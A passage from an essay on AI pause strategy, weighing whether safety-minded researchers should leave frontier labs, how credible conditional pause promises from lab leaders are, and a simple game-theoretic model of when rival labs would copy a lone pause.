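SURA applies to people as well as companies. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, was harsher. In Shapira's podcast interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic". She had called one respected researcher a sellout for joining.

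The case for leaving doesn't depend on the lab slowing down. Someone who gives up a very well-paid job to warn the public is more convincing than someone who gives the same warning but stays. Mowshowitz thinks it obvious that such resignations raise awareness and help the campaign for a pause. The reaction to Coxon supports him, although that summer's break-ins and public agreement from senior colleagues gave Coxon's warning unusual help. Later resignations would probably get less attention.

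The case for staying depends on what the employee can do inside the company. Staff see unreleased models and internal test results months before outsiders do, if outsiders ever see them. They can run experiments on frontier models, which require access to the models and more computing power than most universities have. They can also influence decisions, such as whether a model is ready for release.

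The third benefit is the least certain. Turner spent months trying to improve Google's military contract from inside and never got an answer to his proposal. But OpenAI's halt to GPT-6.1 Astra followed concerns among its own researchers, so staff can sometimes delay a model. Embedded evaluators now give outsiders some of the information that only employees used to have, which slightly weakens the first reason for staying, at least at Anthropic.

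An employee's role also matters, though SURA deliberately ignores it. An engineer who makes training more efficient directly speeds up the race. If he leaves, the lab hires the next-best candidate, and the race slows by the difference in their output plus any work lost while the job is vacant. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab may hire someone who does the same tasks but cares less about the result. The lab may also hardly notice the loss, because much of the ordinary work of making a model follow instructions and stop cheating can be passed off to politicians as alignment research, and most of the people who do that work don't intend to quit. Even if many worried researchers left, the lab might still appear to have a large safety team.

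Staying at a lab also carries a risk, because a researcher who talks cheerfully in public about technical progress gives listeners the impression that experts have the danger under control. Those who stay could counter this by saying, each time they speak, that the race is reckless and that governments should stop it. Hubinger did something like that when he gave his estimate of the risk while still working at Anthropic, and more than a thousand employees signed the July letter without resigning. If someone can't say such things openly at their company, that suggests they have little influence there.

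### Promises to pause if others do

Several leaders of frontier labs have said they would slow down if everyone else did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all other companies and all countries would pause. He replied, "I think so," and added that a slightly slower pace might be good but that coordination was hard. Shapira reproduces the exchange in *Special Report*.

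Anthropic's June offer depended on other leading developers rather than on every company and country. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement it wanted to the international control of nuclear weapons, but said AI is harder to control because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. A company that secretly continued while the others paused could "inherit the lead", so the labs would have to check on one another. Anthropic said it would meet policymakers and other developers over the following months and publish the results.

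A conditional promise to pause is much less likely to take effect if many companies have to join. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to pause. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while the chance that two particular companies agree is 64%. Hassabis's condition included every company and every country, so a single refusal would release him from his promise, and making it committed him to almost nothing.

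Such a remark can still be sincere, and rivals can learn a little from it about what the speaker wants, but it may not commit the company. *Special Report* concerns Sébastien Krier, who leads frontier policy work at Google DeepMind. When another poster wrote that he would probably press a "magic button" for a coordinated slowdown, Krier replied with a meme in which a character points a rifle at someone in a PauseAI hat. Shapira objected to the image and to the doubt it created about whether Hassabis spoke for the company. One employee's joke is weak evidence of company policy, but a remark in an interview doesn't bind anyone either, including whoever runs the lab next.

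Rivals have a similar reason to doubt Anthropic, which had dropped its own commitment to pause only four months before the June offer. A competitor would want evaluators on site before relying on Anthropic's word and halting a training run.

### When rivals would copy a lone pause

When two developers each choose whether to pause or race, both may pause, both may race, or either may pause alone. In the model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, each developer may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

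Suppose each lab values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by its rival at 0.6, and a disaster at 0. If both pause, they later build the technology safely and each has an even chance of coming first, which is worth 0.8 to each lab. If only one races, it wins but runs some risk of disaster. With a 10% risk, for example, racing alone is worth 0.9 to the racer and 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, to the lab that paused. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk is higher because they hurry.

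| Risk if one lab races alone | Risk if both race | Best response to a rival that pauses | Best response to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Race (0.90, against 0.80 for pausing) | Race (0.64, against 0.54) |
| 10% | 50% | Race (0.90, against 0.80) | Pause (0.54, against 0.40) |
| 30% | 40% | Pause (0.80, against 0.70 for racing) | Race (0.48, against 0.42) |
| 30% | 60% | Pause (0.80, against 0.70) | Pause (0.42, against 0.32) |

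With these values, a rival copies a pause if it thinks racing alone carries more than a 20% risk of disaster, and otherwise sprints. This threshold rises the more the labs mind losing to each other. If each lab valued the other's victory at only 0.2, a joint pause would be worth 0.6, and a rival would sprint unless it put the risk of racing alone above 40%. So if Americans and Chinese mind losing to each other more than two American companies do, a lone pause is more likely to work between the two companies than between America and China.

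Irving's proposal is most useful when the risks are 30% and 40%. Each lab then races only because it expects the other to, so a visible pause by one removes the other's reason to continue. If each lab only promises to pause if the other does, both may keep waiting. A lab that pauses first gets 0.80 if its rival follows and 0.42 if it doesn't, compared with 0.48 if it keeps racing. Pausing first is therefore worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 16% chance of following. A time limit on the pause would lower that threshold, because the lab would lose less if its rival didn't follow.

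When the risks are 10% and 20%, the same pause only helps the rival. Both labs would do better by pausing together, which gives each 0.80, than by racing, which gives each 0.64. But each would break the agreement if it could, so they need inspections and penalties, and one lab setting a good example would achieve nothing.

All these figures are what the labs believe. Suppose the leader believes the risks are 30% and 60%, while the laggard believes they are 10% and 20%. Then the leader pauses and the laggard races whatever happens, which is the lopsided outcome in the Leuven model. Publishing evidence of danger may do more to change the laggard's mind than pausing would. But a pause is also evidence, because companies rarely give up money to support a warning they don't believe.

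The researcher Katja Grace similarly argues that people being in an arms race doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. This is a useful reply to anyone who takes the labs' behaviour as evidence that they have no choice. An observer who sees only that two labs are racing can't tell which row of the table they are in. They may be in the first, where racing is each lab's best response to anything the other does. They may be in the third, where each would stop if it trusted the other. Or they may be in the last and have misjudged the danger, so that both are racing against their own interests.

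The labs' statements fit the third row best. Hassabis and Anthropic have both said they would pause if others did. A company in the first row would have no selfish reason to mean this, but it would have a reason to say it, because the statement makes the company sound responsible without requiring it to give anything up.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The best test of how rivals would respond would be for a leading lab to announce a long halt to its frontier training and invite others to join, but none has done so. The closest episodes, such as OpenAI's pause in the summer and Anthropic's six-week delay, were short, and neither company made its restart depend on what competitors did. Alexander's definition also includes a country that restricts AI alone, and much of the objection to that assumes that Chinese companies would take over what American ones gave up. ChinaTalk's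 *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American labs would lose revenue in a slowdown, but that this revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

The difficulty of alignment is also a factual question, and disagreement about it probably explains more of the dispute than anything else. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an earlier post with a similar division, observes that people who expect a race to superintelligence to end in catastrophe tend to work on stopping it by international agreement, while those who think a modest effort on safety would be enough tend to work on making the race go well. Mowshowitz is unsure, and respects people who think Plan C is almost certain to fail. Researchers will learn more as models improve, but Alexander and Habryka have to choose a strategy before they know how hard alignment is.

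The size of the lead depends on which labs count as careful. If Anthropic is the only one, its lead over the next company may be two or three months, which is very little time to solve alignment. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also count, the nearest careless rival might be six months or more behind. Alexander's Plan C is much stronger in the second case, but it relies on companies that many of his critics don't trust, including one that released Astra when its testers couldn't tell whether it was safe.

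Evidence can't settle some of the other disagreements. Pace and Elmore object to people helping build something that might kill everyone, and they would still object if a replacement were proven to be slightly worse. Buterin asks whether a plan would be acceptable if every group followed it, which is a moral test, not a prediction of what other groups will do. Alexander judges plans mostly by whether humanity survives, so he can consider it noble for one lab to quit alone and still oppose it.

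Buterin and Alexander also disagree about consent. In Plan C, a few companies take a risk on behalf of billions of people who haven't agreed to it. Even if Alexander is right that a really good version would work nine times in ten, somebody still has to decide whether a one in ten chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Buterin doesn't want a small coalition to make that decision. Alexander would prefer that it didn't have to, but thinks that if governments fail to agree on a pause, a careful company will decide better than a careless one.
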